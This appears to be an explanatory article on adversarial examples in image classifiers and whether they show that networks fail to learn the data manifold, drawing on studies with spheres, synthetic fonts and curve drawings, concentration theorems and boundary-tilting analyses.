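# Adversarial examples as evidence about what image classifiers learn of the data manifold

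## What an adversarial example is and what it might show

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a machine-learning model misclassify it, while people still recognize it correctly. The best-known cases are photographs. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) made barely visible changes to a random selection of photographs, and AlexNet, then a leading image classifier, labelled every altered picture "ostrich".

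Adversarial examples are a security problem, but researchers have also treated them as evidence about what a classifier learns. Natural photographs occupy a tiny part of the space of possible pixel arrays, and many researchers think this part lies close to a smooth, low-dimensional surface, the data manifold. If a barely visible change flips the label, the classifier may never have learned that surface, and it may rely on features other than the ones people use. Whether these conclusions follow depends on which of at least three meanings of "learning the manifold" is intended.

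### Images, classifiers and budgets

A digital colour image is a list of numbers, three for each pixel (the brightness of red, green and blue). CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cat and truck, has images of 32 × 32 pixels, so each is a list of 3,072 numbers. A standard input from ImageNet, a larger collection with far more classes, has 224 × 224 pixels and therefore 150,528 numbers. If every number runs from 0 to 1, an image is a point in pixel space, a cube with one dimension for each number. Every point in the cube is an image, though nearly all of them look like static.

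A classifier is a function from pixel space to a list of probabilities, one per class, and it labels an image with the class that has the highest probability. The function is defined on the whole cube of possible pixel values, so it labels static too. Training adjusts the function's parameters to lower a loss, a number that is high when the classifier assigns the correct class a low probability.

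Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, give the usual definition of an attack. For an image $x$ with correct class $c^*$, the attacker needs a perturbation $\delta$ such that

$$\arg\max_c\, p(c \mid x+\delta) \neq c^* \quad \text{and} \quad \|\delta\|_p \leq \epsilon .$$

The number ε is the perturbation budget. Under the L-infinity norm, it caps the change to each value, and the usual cap for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or eight steps on a 255-step brightness scale. Under the L2 norm, it caps the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation. Both caps are rough stand-ins for "looks the same to a person", and they only make sense when small. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that a budget above 0.5 per value would let an attacker turn any image into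 a uniform grey square.

To find δ, an attacker who has the network's parameters computes the input gradient, which gives how much a small change in each pixel value would change the loss. The quickest method moves every value by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss. A stronger method, projected gradient descent, takes many smaller steps, recomputes the gradient at each one, and reduces any total change that exceeds the budget to the maximum allowed.

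### The discovery

Szegedy and colleagues chose a wrong label for an image and searched for the smallest perturbation that would produce it. They tested networks that classify handwritten digits from the MNIST collection, AlexNet, and a large network trained on YouTube images. For every image they tried, they found a perturbation that was hard to see.

On the digits, an average change of about 0.06 per pixel was enough to reduce a small network's accuracy to zero. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, which makes the digits nearly unreadable, still left 51% of them correctly classified. So the direction of the change matters far more than its size. The perturbations also carried over between networks. A separate network with layers of 100 units misclassified 20.3% of the examples built against a network with two layers of 200 units, but made no errors on digits with larger random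 noise. This makes it hard to dismiss the examples as accidents of a single training run.

A second group, working in computer security, reached much the same method. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first published in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) studied how easily someone could disguise a malicious PDF file. They ran gradient descent on the scores of neural networks and support vector machines (an older kind of classifier), staying within a maximum distance of the original file. They also noticed that training hardly constrains a classifier's score in regions without data. Their search could enter such a region and get stuck, so they added a term that pulled it back towards regions where legitimate samples were dense.

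### Why the picture survives and the label does not

One feature that people plausibly use is the contrast between a dark ear and a bright sky, measured as the difference in average brightness between two patches. With a budget of 8/255, or about 0.031, an attacker can reduce this difference by at most about 0.063, by brightening every pixel in the ear and darkening every pixel in the sky by the full budget. If the patches originally differed by 0.5, they still differ by at least 0.437, and the ear is still plainly an ear. Larger patches do not help the attacker, because an average over a thousand pixels can move no further than a single pixel can.

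A sum behaves differently. Suppose a classifier's score is a weighted sum of all 3,072 values, with weights of size 0.1, some positive and some negative. An attacker who knows the signs raises the values with positive weights and lowers the rest, so that every change pushes the score the same way:

$$0.0314 \times 0.1 \times 3072 \approx 9.6 .$$

If the signs of the changes are random, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical total grows only with the square root of the number of values:

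$$0.0314 \times 0.1 \times \sqrt{3072} \approx 0.17 .$$

The chosen perturbation is about 55 times as effective as a random one of the same size. For an image with 150,528 values, the ratio would be about 388.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argues that ordinary linear behaviour is enough to cause adversarial examples when the input has many dimensions. Earlier speculation had blamed the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. The paper tests its argument on logistic regression, which is linear by construction, trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. The model misclassified 1.6% of normal digits and 99% of perturbed ones, with each pixel changed by at most 0.25. That is a large change, but MNIST digits are almost pure black and white, and people can still read them easily. The single-step method also worked on deeper networks, as expected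 if those networks are close to linear around each image.

The known weakness of the linear account is that iterative attacks beat single-step ones. If a network were linear within the budget, one gradient computation would find the worst perturbation and further steps would add nothing. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to resist attack and found that its accuracy was 56.1% against the single-step method, 50.0% against seven steps and 45.8% against twenty. They also found successful perturbations that pointed partly *against* the original gradient, which would not happen if the function were linear. For small budgets, they report that the loss is often linear enough for a single step to come close to the iterative result. The linear account therefore looks like a decent approximation that gets worse as the budget grows.

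Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, wrote that the manifold assumption, on which adversarial examples leave the data manifold, had superseded the linear explanation. But the two don't really conflict. The linear explanation shows how thousands of invisible changes can add up to a large one. It doesn't explain which directions in pixel space a trained network is sensitive to, or why training makes it sensitive to them.

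### Adversarial training and robust accuracy

The main defence is adversarial training: at each step, search for the worst perturbation of each training image within the budget, then train on the result with the original label. Mądry and colleagues write it as a minimum over a maximum,

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \leq \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big],$$

where θ stands for the network's parameters and $L$ for the loss. Because every perturbed image keeps its label, the procedure builds in a human judgement that nothing within the budget changes what the picture shows. Random noise is a poor substitute for the search. In the experiments of Goodfellow and colleagues, adversarial training cut a digit network's error on single-step adversarial examples from 89.4% to 17.9%, while training with random noise of the same maximum size left it at 86% or higher.

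Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under attack. Ideally, it would count only images for which no perturbation within the budget causes a misclassification, but nobody can check every perturbation. Researchers instead run a standard set of strong attacks, most often a group of four called AutoAttack, and count the images the model still classifies correctly. Salvatore and colleagues note that this gives an upper bound, since a better attack might cause more misclassifications.

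Ordinary training gives essentially no robustness. Salvatore and colleagues examined a standard CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% accuracy on clean images and 0% robust accuracy at a perturbation budget of 8/255. Robustness has improved considerably since then, and *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) gathers results for 186 adversarially trained models. The most robust CIFAR-10 model at that budget reaches 93.6% on clean images and 75.28% under attack, but the average over 98 such models is 87.49% and 53.44%. The best ordinary classifier gets 99.5% on clean images. Part of the gap in clean accuracy reflects the robust models' weaker architectures, but they still lose 7.9 points on average against ordinary models of the same architecture.

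### The image manifold

A manifold of dimension $k$ is a set that looks like flat $k$-dimensional space up close. The surface of the Earth is a two-dimensional manifold in three-dimensional space. At each point, a flat tangent space contains the directions one can walk in, and the perpendicular directions lead up into the air or down into the ground. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) applies this geometry to images. If $P_x$ is the matrix that projects onto the tangent space at image $x$, any small perturbation $u$ splits into an on-manifold part $P_x u$ and an off-manifold part $u - P_x u$. Dimming the light in a photograph of a cat moves the image along the manifold, while adding faint static moves it off the manifold.

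Several observations suggest that natural images have few degrees of freedom. *Neural Density Estimation and Likelihood-free Inference* (2019) gives the example of a scene in which the positions of the objects and the light source can vary, but the pixels cannot all vary independently. In *Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis*, Loaiza-Ganem, Ross and colleagues (2024) add that picking pixel values at random would practically never produce a natural image, while any natural image can be deformed slightly to give another. They also point out that images compress well without visible loss, and that generative models can produce convincing images from a small number of variables.

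The dimension of an image set can also be estimated directly from the distances between each image and its nearest neighbours, because the number of neighbours within a given radius in a $k$-dimensional set grows roughly as the radius to the power $k$. Pope, Zhu and colleagues used a method of this kind in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (2021) and estimated 13 to 26 dimensions for CIFAR-10 and 26 to 43 for ImageNet, depending on how many neighbours they used. When they tested the method on artificial images from a generator with only ten free inputs, the estimates settled around ten.

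These figures are uncertain. Pope and colleagues call the manifold hypothesis controversial and say that one cannot be sure a dataset resembles a sample from a manifold. Salvatore and colleagues warn that a related neighbour-based estimator comes out too low unless the number of samples is exponential in the true dimension. There may also be no single manifold. *A Connection Between Score Matching and Local Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) describes real data as lying on several disconnected pieces, each possibly with its own dimension. Even if the true figure were ten times the estimate, though, it would still be a small fraction of 3,072.

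If CIFAR-10 images lie on a 26-dimensional manifold, a perturbation in a random direction has on average 26/3,072 of its squared length along the manifold, which is less than 1%. Nearly every small change to an image therefore takes it off the manifold, so the fact that an adversarial perturbation does too is weak evidence of anything.

### The inference and its three readings

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function from an image to a number. A measure of how furry the subject looks could be a feature, and so could a weighted sum of pixels that has no meaning to people. They call a feature useful if it correlates with the label, and non-robust if a perturbation within the budget can destroy or reverse that correlation.

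The argument from adversarial examples then runs as follows:

1. The perturbation leaves intact the features by which people recognise the object.
2. The model's label changes.
3. A model that had learned the manifold of natural images would have kept its label.
4. So the model did not learn the manifold.

Versions of this appeared early. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that classifiers with excellent test scores "are not learning the true underlying concepts", and compared them to a Potemkin village because they work well on natural data but fail at improbable points. *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers*, a set of slides for a Carnegie Mellon reading group in November 2014, infers that people's feature space must be very different from the network's. The slides also suggest a more modest explanation, which is that even ten million training images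 leave big gaps around every point in so large a space, and training a network to do well on those images does not require it to behave smoothly in the gaps.

The patch arithmetic supports premise 1 for outlines, colours and other features that average over a region, although only experiments with people can show what they notice. Premise 2 is beyond dispute. Premise 3 is the difficult one, because it is true under some meanings of "learned the manifold" and false under others.

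It could mean *on-manifold accuracy*: the model correctly labels all or nearly all points on the manifold. An ordinary adversarial example does not count against this if it lies off the manifold. The relevant counterexample is what Stutz and colleagues call an on-manifold adversarial example, a misclassified point that stays on the manifold and keeps its true class. Premise 3 fails on this reading. Srinivas and colleagues observe that even the best possible classifier, with perfect knowledge of how the data arise, is undefined off the manifold because every class has probability zero there.

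It could instead mean *off-manifold robustness*: the model's output changes less when an input leaves the manifold than when it moves along it. Srinivas and colleagues make this a ratio. For a model output $f$ and random noise $u$ with off-manifold part $u_{\text{off}}$, they require

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\big(f(x+u_{\text{off}})-f(x)\big)^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\big(f(x+u)-f(x)\big)^2} \leq \rho ,$$

and the smaller ρ is, the less the output depends on off-manifold change. One flipped label does not settle this either, because the definition compares two kinds of sensitivity. A model could be fragile in both directions and still be less fragile off the manifold.

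In the remaining sense, a model has learned the manifold of a class if the set of all inputs it assigns to that class with high confidence matches the set of images people would accept as members of the class. Salvatore and colleagues call the model's set the *perceptual manifold* of the class, and they count a probability above 0.9 as high confidence. An adversarial example is direct evidence that the two sets do not match, since people accept the perturbed cat as a cat and the model does not. But it does not show how far the sets differ overall, because it is a mismatch at only one point.

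A toy example shows how much these properties can differ. Suppose every value in a picture is 0.5, or mid-grey, except the first, which lies between 0 and 0.3 in pictures of class "dark" and between 0.7 and 1 in pictures of class "bright". All the pictures then lie along a single line in a space of 3,072 dimensions. Classifier A subtracts 0.5 from the first value and answers "bright" if the result is positive. Classifier B does the same, but before checking the sign, it also subtracts 0.5 from each of the other values and adds 0.1 times the sum of those differences.

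On the pictures of this world the extra term is always zero, so A and B give identical scores and are both always right. No test set of these pictures could distinguish them. B's extra weights don't affect the loss, so training would not remove them unless the method shrinks all weights. Off the manifold, however, the two classifiers differ in robustness. With a budget of 8/255, an attacker can shift B's score by about 9.6 without changing the first value, although the score on a real picture is never more than 0.5 from zero. The same attack leaves A's score unchanged.

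A still does badly on the perceptual manifold. It labels any array of static "bright" if the first value is high enough, so the set of inputs it labels "bright" has all 3,072 dimensions, while the pictures of that class form a short line segment. A classifier that reversed all of A's labels would be just as insensitive to off-manifold change but would get every picture wrong.

Real image manifolds are curved, and their classes can come close together, so none of this shows that actual networks resemble B. It does show that the evidence has to match what is meant by learning the manifold. For instance, when Goodfellow and colleagues compare classifiers to a Potemkin village, they accept that the classifiers perform well on natural data and locate the failure at points that natural data almost never reach. Their criticism concerns behaviour off the manifold, so it could apply even to a classifier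 with perfect accuracy on the manifold.

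## Classifiers tested on data whose manifold is known

Nobody has a formula for the manifold of natural photographs, so when a classifier mislabels a slightly altered photograph, it is hard to tell whether the altered photograph is still on the manifold. With artificial data, researchers can generate every example by a known rule and search for errors on the manifold itself.

### Two spheres in 500 dimensions

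Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) used the simplest data of this kind in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, first titled *Adversarial Spheres*. The two classes are concentric spheres in 500-dimensional space, with radii 1 and 1.3. Every point on a sphere is equally likely. A perfect classifier only has to measure a point's distance from the centre.

They trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points, then tested it on 20 million new ones, half from each sphere. It made no mistakes. They then searched for mistakes with a version of projected gradient descent that rescaled the point to its original length after every step to keep it on its sphere. This search found misclassified points close to ordinary ones. From a random point on the inner sphere, the nearest error was on average 0.18 away, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random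 points were 1.25 apart.

These errors lie on the manifold, and their true class is known. So a network can label nearly every point on a manifold correctly, as far as random testing can detect, and still have an error close to a typical point.

It is debatable whether 0.18 is a small distance, since the gap between the spheres is only 0.3 and a move of 0.18 straight outwards would cover more than half the way to the other class. The effect also depends on dimension. When Gilmer and colleagues trained networks in fewer than 100 dimensions, their search found no errors in the trained networks, though this doesn't prove that there were none. In 100 dimensions, the average distance to an error levelled off at about 0.7.

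To see how such errors arise, they trained a simpler network whose hidden units square their inputs. Its decision boundary is always an ellipsoid centred on the origin. After a rotation of the coordinates, the boundary is the set of points where

$$\sum_{i=1}^{500} \alpha_i z_i^2 = 1 ,$$

and the network assigns a point to the inner sphere if the sum is below 1. The ellipsoid crosses axis $i$ at a distance of $1/\sqrt{\alpha_i}$ from the centre. It therefore separates the spheres perfectly only if every $\alpha_i$ lies between $1/1.3^2 \approx 0.59$ and 1. When the supply of fresh training data was unlimited, the network met this condition on all 500 axes. When the training set had one million points, the network still classified 20 million random points correctly, but most of its axes were wrong. (The paper gives the number both as 325 and as 394.)

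The network still classifies random points correctly because a random point's length is spread over all 500 coordinates. On the inner sphere each $z_i^2$ is around 1/500, so the sum is close to the average of the $\alpha_i$. If that average is 0.8, inner points score about 0.8 and outer points about 0.8 × 1.69 ≈ 1.35, and both are on the correct side of 1 whatever the individual values are. An $\alpha_i$ of 1.2 causes errors only at points whose length is concentrated on that axis or on others like it. A gradient search moves directly toward such points, which random sampling almost never produces.

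Training does not necessarily correct these axes. Gilmer and colleagues trained the squaring network starting from a perfect solution. The average loss fell, but after 1,000 steps their search found errors. The loss falls as the network becomes more confident on typical points, and points too rare to be in the training data don't affect it.

### A bound that holds for every classifier

For the spheres there is also a theorem linking the error rate to the distance from the nearest error. Let $E$ be the set of points on the inner sphere that a classifier gets wrong, $\mu(E)$ the fraction of the sphere that $E$ covers, and $d(E)$ the average distance from a random point to the nearest member of $E$. In $n$ dimensions, the largest possible average distance is approximately

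$$d(E) \approx \frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu(E))}{\sqrt{n}} ,$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. The proof starts from an older result: among all error sets of a given size, the one that stays furthest from the average point is a cap, the piece of a sphere that a flat cut slices off. One coordinate of a random point has a standard deviation of only $1/\sqrt{n}$. Nearly the whole sphere is therefore close to the equator, whichever point one picks as the pole, and even a small cap has to reach down almost that far.

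With 500 dimensions and a 1% error rate, the limit is 2.33/22.4, or about 0.10. With an error rate of one in ten million, it is 5.2/22.4, or about 0.23. Cutting errors by a factor of 100,000 little more than doubles the limit. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks, using three designs and training sets of different sizes, and the measured distances were all close to the theoretical maximum. On this dataset, a network can therefore become much more robust only by making far fewer errors.

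They did not claim the same for images, and their check on MNIST suggests that it does not hold there. They constructed an artificial error set that contains 1% of the digits but is on average 6.59 away from a digit. A convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of only 1.3. The geometry of the digits would therefore allow much more robustness than the network achieved, so something other than the error rate must account for the difference.

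### Letters from a differentiable generator

A sphere has only one direction that leads off it. Stutz and colleagues needed data more like images to study perturbations that leave the manifold, so they made a dataset called FONTS. A program takes the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces, shifts, shears, scales and rotates them at random, and draws them at 28 × 28 pixels. The latent variables (the letter, the typeface and six transformation parameters) completely determine each image. The program is differentiable, so one can compute how a small change in the parameters affects each pixel.

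This makes it possible to project a perturbed image back onto the manifold. Stutz and colleagues kept the letter and typeface fixed and used gradient descent to find the transformation parameters whose image was closest to the perturbed one. They did this for 4,377 ordinary adversarial examples, built with an L-infinity budget of 0.3. The closest image was almost always the original. The perturbed image's distance from the manifold was therefore about equal to the length of the perturbation, which means the perturbation was almost perpendicular to the manifold.

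There are two reasons to expect adversarial perturbations to be nearly perpendicular to the manifold. First, the manifold has only six parameters in a space of 784 pixels, so even a random perturbation would be almost perpendicular to it, as with CIFAR-10. Second, Stutz and colleagues point out that a well-trained network's loss is close to zero everywhere on the nearby manifold, so the loss hardly changes along the manifold and its gradient has to point away from it. A network with good on-manifold accuracy should therefore have perpendicular adversarial perturbations. They are still evidence against its off-manifold robustness, because the loss rises much faster when an image leaves the manifold than when it moves along it. Measuring this angle for photographs requires estimating the manifold first.

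To look for errors on the manifold, Stutz and colleagues perturbed the latent variables instead of the pixels. If $z$ stands for the latent variables of an image with class $y$, and $\text{dec}$ for the drawing program, the attack solves

$$\max_{\|\zeta\|_\infty \leq 0.3} L\big(f(\text{dec}(z+\zeta)),\, y\big) .$$

Any $\zeta$ the search finds produces a letter that the program could have drawn. To be an on-manifold adversarial example, the new image $\tilde{x}$ must also satisfy $f(\tilde{x}) \neq y$ and $p(y \mid \tilde{x}) > p(y' \mid \tilde{x})$ for every other class $y'$. The second condition means that the original class must still be the most probable one under $p$, the true distribution of the data.

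The condition on the true class matters because a small perturbation can change that class. Suppose that all members of one class sit at 0 and all members of another at 0.1. Moving a point from 0 to 0.1 turns it into a member of the other class, so a classifier is right to change its answer. Stutz and colleagues used this reasoning against a well-known theoretical argument by Tsipras and colleagues that accuracy and robustness must conflict. They showed that the attacker's perturbation can change which class is more probable in the toy dataset behind that argument.

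They then varied the amount of training data from 250 to 40,000 images and trained five networks at each size. As the training set grew, test error fell and the on-manifold attack succeeded less often. The success rate of ordinary pixel attacks hardly changed, and in fully connected networks it stayed near 100% whatever the test error. Perturbations built against a separate network succeeded much less often. On handwritten characters and pictures of clothing, their success rate was sometimes 10% or less, compared with 80% or more for perturbations built against the tested network itself. On FONTS and the handwritten characters, their success rate was also roughly independent of test error.

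Training on adversarial examples shows the same separation. On-manifold adversarial training replaces each training image with the nearby image that the latent search finds to be worst for the classifier. On FONTS this reduced test error considerably, especially with few training images, but it did not improve robustness to pixel attacks. Ordinary adversarial training did improve that robustness, but it needed roughly 1.5 to 2 times as much data to match the accuracy of normal training. Training on more data from the manifold evidently helps a network learn the manifold but teaches it very little about the space around it.

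### On-manifold examples and ordinary test errors

Stutz and colleagues conclude that on-manifold adversarial examples are simply generalization errors, or mistakes on new data from the same source as the training set. In one sense this is true by definition, because a large enough test set could in principle contain any misclassified image that lies on the manifold and keeps its true class. In practice, though, random testing can miss such errors. On the spheres, 20 million random points included no errors, yet a search found errors close to typical points. It is more useful to test whether the errors found by a search resemble those found by random sampling.

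Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, compared attacks on the latent variables with attacks on the pixels, using drawings of a single curve that either crosses itself or doesn't. A program computes both the drawing and the correct answer from the latent variables, so they could check the true label again after every perturbation. They trained a standard image network on 66 million drawings, about 55 times the size of the ImageNet training set, each shown only once. Its accuracy on new drawings was 98.75%. Under the most effective attack on the latent variables it was still 94.8%, but a pixel attack with an L2 budget of 0.15, a change that is very hard to see, cut it to 12.86%.

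They also estimated how difficult each drawing was by measuring the smallest change to its latent variables that would change the true answer. About 6% of all drawings were within the smallest distance they tested from the true boundary, compared with 53% of the drawings that the network got wrong without any attack. The on-manifold adversarial errors were closer to the boundary than typical drawings but further from it than ordinary errors, and many of them look ambiguous to people as well. Pixel attacks worked on both easy and difficult drawings.

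The claim that on-manifold examples are generalization errors holds fairly well here. The latent attack raised the error rate from 1.25% to 5.2%, and some of the new errors were on drawings well away from the true boundary. The result is also much milder than on the spheres, where typical points had errors nearby. One likely reason is that the curves have fewer real degrees of freedom. Their latent code has 1,200 numbers, but these only set the strengths, frequencies and phases of slow waves over a short interval, so many different settings must give nearly the same curve.

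Kindermans and Staats then trained a network on drawings with random noise added to every pixel, which in effect thickened the manifold until it included the perturbed images. Accuracy under the same pixel attack rose from 12.86% to 92.84%. Noise had barely helped in the MNIST experiments of Goodfellow and colleagues, and Kindermans and Staats acknowledge that it helps much less on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Their result shows that a network can learn to ignore off-manifold changes when it has plenty of data about them, at least in a task this clean.

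The evidence is weaker for real images because the manifold has to be learned. Stutz and colleagues trained a separate generative model for each class, which compressed each image into ten numbers and reconstructed it from them. On EMNIST, a large set of handwritten characters, attacks that altered these numbers produced sensible changes, such as removing the tail of an 8, and their success rates closely followed test error. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs that the networks had to classify as male or female, most of the supposed on-manifold examples were not very realistic. A network that mislabels an unrealistic face may be making an off-manifold error.

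Using one generative model per class also assumes that the classes lie on separate manifolds. Kindermans and Staats object that this is false even for handwritten digits, where a 1 and a 7 can be indistinguishable. Separate models leave no boundary between classes in the latent space, so there is no way to measure how difficult an example is. When Stutz and colleagues tried a single model for all classes, the attack often crossed the true class boundary, and training on the resulting examples slightly reduced accuracy.

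### Whether high dimension makes errors unavoidable

The theorem about spheres is one case of concentration of measure. In many high-dimensional spaces, any set that contains half of the probability has nearly all of the remaining probability close to it. So if a classifier assigns less than half of such a space to a class, most points in that class must be close to points it classifies differently.

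Shafahi and colleagues proved a result of this kind for the cube of all possible images, which Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, restate and examine. Suppose a classifier gives class $i$ less than half of the cube, and let $U_i$ be the highest probability density that the class reaches anywhere. Then the chance that a random member of the class is misclassified, or has an adversarial example within L2 distance ε, is at least

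$$1 - U_i\,\frac{e^{-\pi\epsilon^2}}{2\pi\epsilon} .$$

If ten classes each filled a tenth of the cube evenly, $U_i$ would be 10, and the chance would be at least 93% at a distance of 1, however the classifier was trained. For an image of CIFAR-10 size, that distance corresponds to a typical change of less than five brightness steps per value.

The guarantee depends strongly on $U_i$, however. If a class instead fills a box that spans 90% of the range of each of the 3,072 values, even this mild restriction raises the density to about $10^{140}$, and the formula gives no guarantee until ε reaches about 10. A perturbation of that size typically changes each value by 18% of the full brightness range, which is easy to see. If a class lies on a low-dimensional manifold, its density there is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee at any distance.

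*Can We Rely on AI?* (2023) replies to such impossibility results that the relevant dimension may be the intrinsic one, which could be much lower than the number of pixels. Pope and colleagues estimate 13 to 43 dimensions for common image sets, which would make a large difference. On a sphere in 26 dimensions, a 1% error rate allows an average distance of 0.46 to the nearest error, compared with 0.10 in 500 dimensions. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) estimates concentration from samples of real datasets and concludes that it is not the only reason existing classifiers are vulnerable, which suggests that the theorems explain only part of the vulnerability.

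But low intrinsic dimension only helps with errors on the manifold. Classifier B in the toy example was fragile off the manifold even though the manifold was a single line. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found something similar when they compared the same images at different resolutions. As resolution increased, the share of pixel space that each class occupies shrank exponentially, contrary to what the concentration theorems assume, yet attacks became easier. When Kindermans and Staats doubled the width and height of their drawings, ordinary accuracy rose to 99.59% and the strongest latent attack only lowered it to 98.62%, but the network became more vulnerable to pixel attacks. Doubling the resolution adds pixels without adding new kinds of curve, so in this case off-manifold fragility seems to depend on the number of pixels rather than the dimension of the manifold.

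Other theory concerns untrained networks with random weights. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) bounds how far a fixed input with $d$ values at each position must move before the sign of the network's output changes. For a broad family of networks, the distance is at most $\tau/\sqrt{d-2}$ times the length of the input, with probability at least $1-2e^{-\tau^2/32}$ (leaving aside outputs of exactly zero). With $\tau = 10$ and about 10,000 values per position, there is at least a 91% chance of a sign change within a tenth of the input's length. The formula gives nothing useful for a colour photograph, which has three values per position, so the result is informative only for inputs with many more values per position.

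*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) reduces the distance to roughly the input's length divided by the square root of its total number of values, which is essentially the smallest possible, and proves that a single gradient step usually suffices. In a random network of this kind, the output and the length of its gradient are both of moderate size however large the input is, and the gradient barely changes nearby. A step of fixed length therefore flips the output's sign, and that step becomes smaller relative to the input as the input gains values and gets longer. The proof needs a fixed depth, layers that do not widen much, and a smooth activation function. Some limit on depth is unavoidable because a sufficiently deep random network will probably give every input the same sign, according to a theorem in *Adversarial Examples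 in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (2021).

A network with random weights has learned neither a manifold nor any features, so its adversarial examples cannot result from learning the wrong ones. This suggests that networks start out fragile, and training may or may not change that. Trained networks may behave differently, because their outputs on real images are no longer close to zero. Ilyas and colleagues also object to purely geometric accounts, because ordinary training on modified images with the same number of pixels produced a more robust network.

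### The argument over squiggles

In *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, Davis (2024) uses the spheres to argue that gradient descent can fit a function that is right almost everywhere and still miss the simple rule behind the data. Davis points out that a person would not need a million points to notice that every one has a length of exactly 1 or 1.3. A commenter inferred that if a network learns a distorted boundary when the true one is a sphere, it will presumably also learn a distorted one when the true boundary is complicated, and the distortions will not match those complications.

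The ellipsoid is a poor example of a squiggle, though, because it is as smooth as a sphere and only its proportions are wrong. It shows that a million points are not enough to determine the lengths of 500 axes, and with unlimited data the same network found the perfect solution. The larger network fits Davis's description better. Its boundary was close to ideal in flat slices through random directions, but it was badly warped in slices through an adversarial direction, where the network classified some points more than 2 units from the centre as members of the inner sphere.

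One commenter on *Ironing Out the Squiggles* doubted that real categories have smooth boundaries. Whether a business plan will succeed, for example, may depend on tiny details in a fractal way. In that case no robust classifier could exist, and it would hardly matter that networks fail to find one. Another participant replied that a boundary does not have to be smooth to be learnable. The worry is that a model could be accurate on every normal plan and still fail on one built to exploit it. For photographs the reply seems stronger than the objection, because people's labels do not change under these perturbations, which means the true boundary does not pass close to most photographs, however jagged it may be elsewhere.

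Szegedy and colleagues found that adversarial examples transfer between networks. Davis sees this as a difficulty for the view that the examples come from sloppy fitting, since two hastily written programs would be unlikely to share a bug. A commenter replied that programmers working on the same puzzle often do write the same bug. That is plausible for networks with the same training data, but the analogy does not provide a mechanism.

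The background to the post is a 2018 disagreement between two AI alignment researchers. Eliezer Yudkowsky expected gradient descent to leave "weird squiggles" in whatever a network learns, and did not think any realistic amount of extra computing power would remove them. Paul Christiano guessed that classifying every perturbed image correctly takes a bigger network and more data than classifying most of them correctly, and that with enough of both, adversarial training would probably work. Davis leans towards Christiano's view, mainly because, in experiments, perturbations made against robust networks also changed what people saw.

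The artificial datasets give each of them some support. The squaring network became perfect once it had enough data, and noise training removed most of the pixel-space errors on the drawings of curves. But the larger network still made errors on the spheres after 50 million examples, even though a single measurement of length would solve that problem. Kindermans and Staats do not expect noise training to scale indefinitely, because the volume around the manifold grows exponentially with the size of the perturbations a network must withstand.

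## Perturbations measured against an estimated image manifold

Researchers have estimated the manifold near real images mainly to test a family of geometric explanations for adversarial examples. According to these explanations, a classifier's decision boundary (the surface where its predicted label changes) passes very close to the data in directions along which the data hardly vary.

### Tilted boundaries

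In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) studied linear classifiers, whose boundary is flat. They began by objecting to the linear account of Goodfellow and colleagues. In a larger image, a perturbation adds more to a weighted sum of pixels, but the sum itself is also larger, so the ratio stays the same. When they enlarged handwritten 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, a linear support vector machine had a 2.7% error at both sizes, and fooling it on 99% of the digits took about the same change per pixel.

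They also designed a problem in which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. The left half of every image is random noise, and the right half is all black in one class and all white in the other. The trained classifier ignored the noise, so the only way to change its label was to turn the right half grey and then the opposite colour, which people would notice.

Linearity alone is therefore not enough to explain adversarial examples, and Tanay and Griffin argue that the angle of the boundary matters. They compare other classifiers with one that assigns each image to the class whose average image is nearer. The shortest path across that classifier's boundary leads from one average towards the other. If the boundary tilts towards a direction in which the data barely vary, almost every image keeps its label, but the boundary now runs alongside the data, so the shortest path across it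 is much shorter. In the toy example, classifier B's boundary is tilted this way, by about 80° from A's. An average picture is 0.35 from A's boundary and 0.06 from B's.

For normally distributed data there is an exact formula. Let $v$ be the variance across the untilted boundary and $v_z$ the variance in the direction of tilt. Tilting from angle $\theta_1$ to $\theta_2$ changes the label of a fraction

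$$\frac{1}{\pi}\left[\arctan\!\left(\sqrt{\tfrac{v_z}{v}}\,\tan\theta_2\right)-\arctan\!\left(\sqrt{\tfrac{v_z}{v}}\,\tan\theta_1\right)\right]$$

of the data. If $v_z$ is a millionth of $v$, a tilt from 9° to 81° changes only 0.2% of the labels, although it brings the boundary about six times closer to a typical point.

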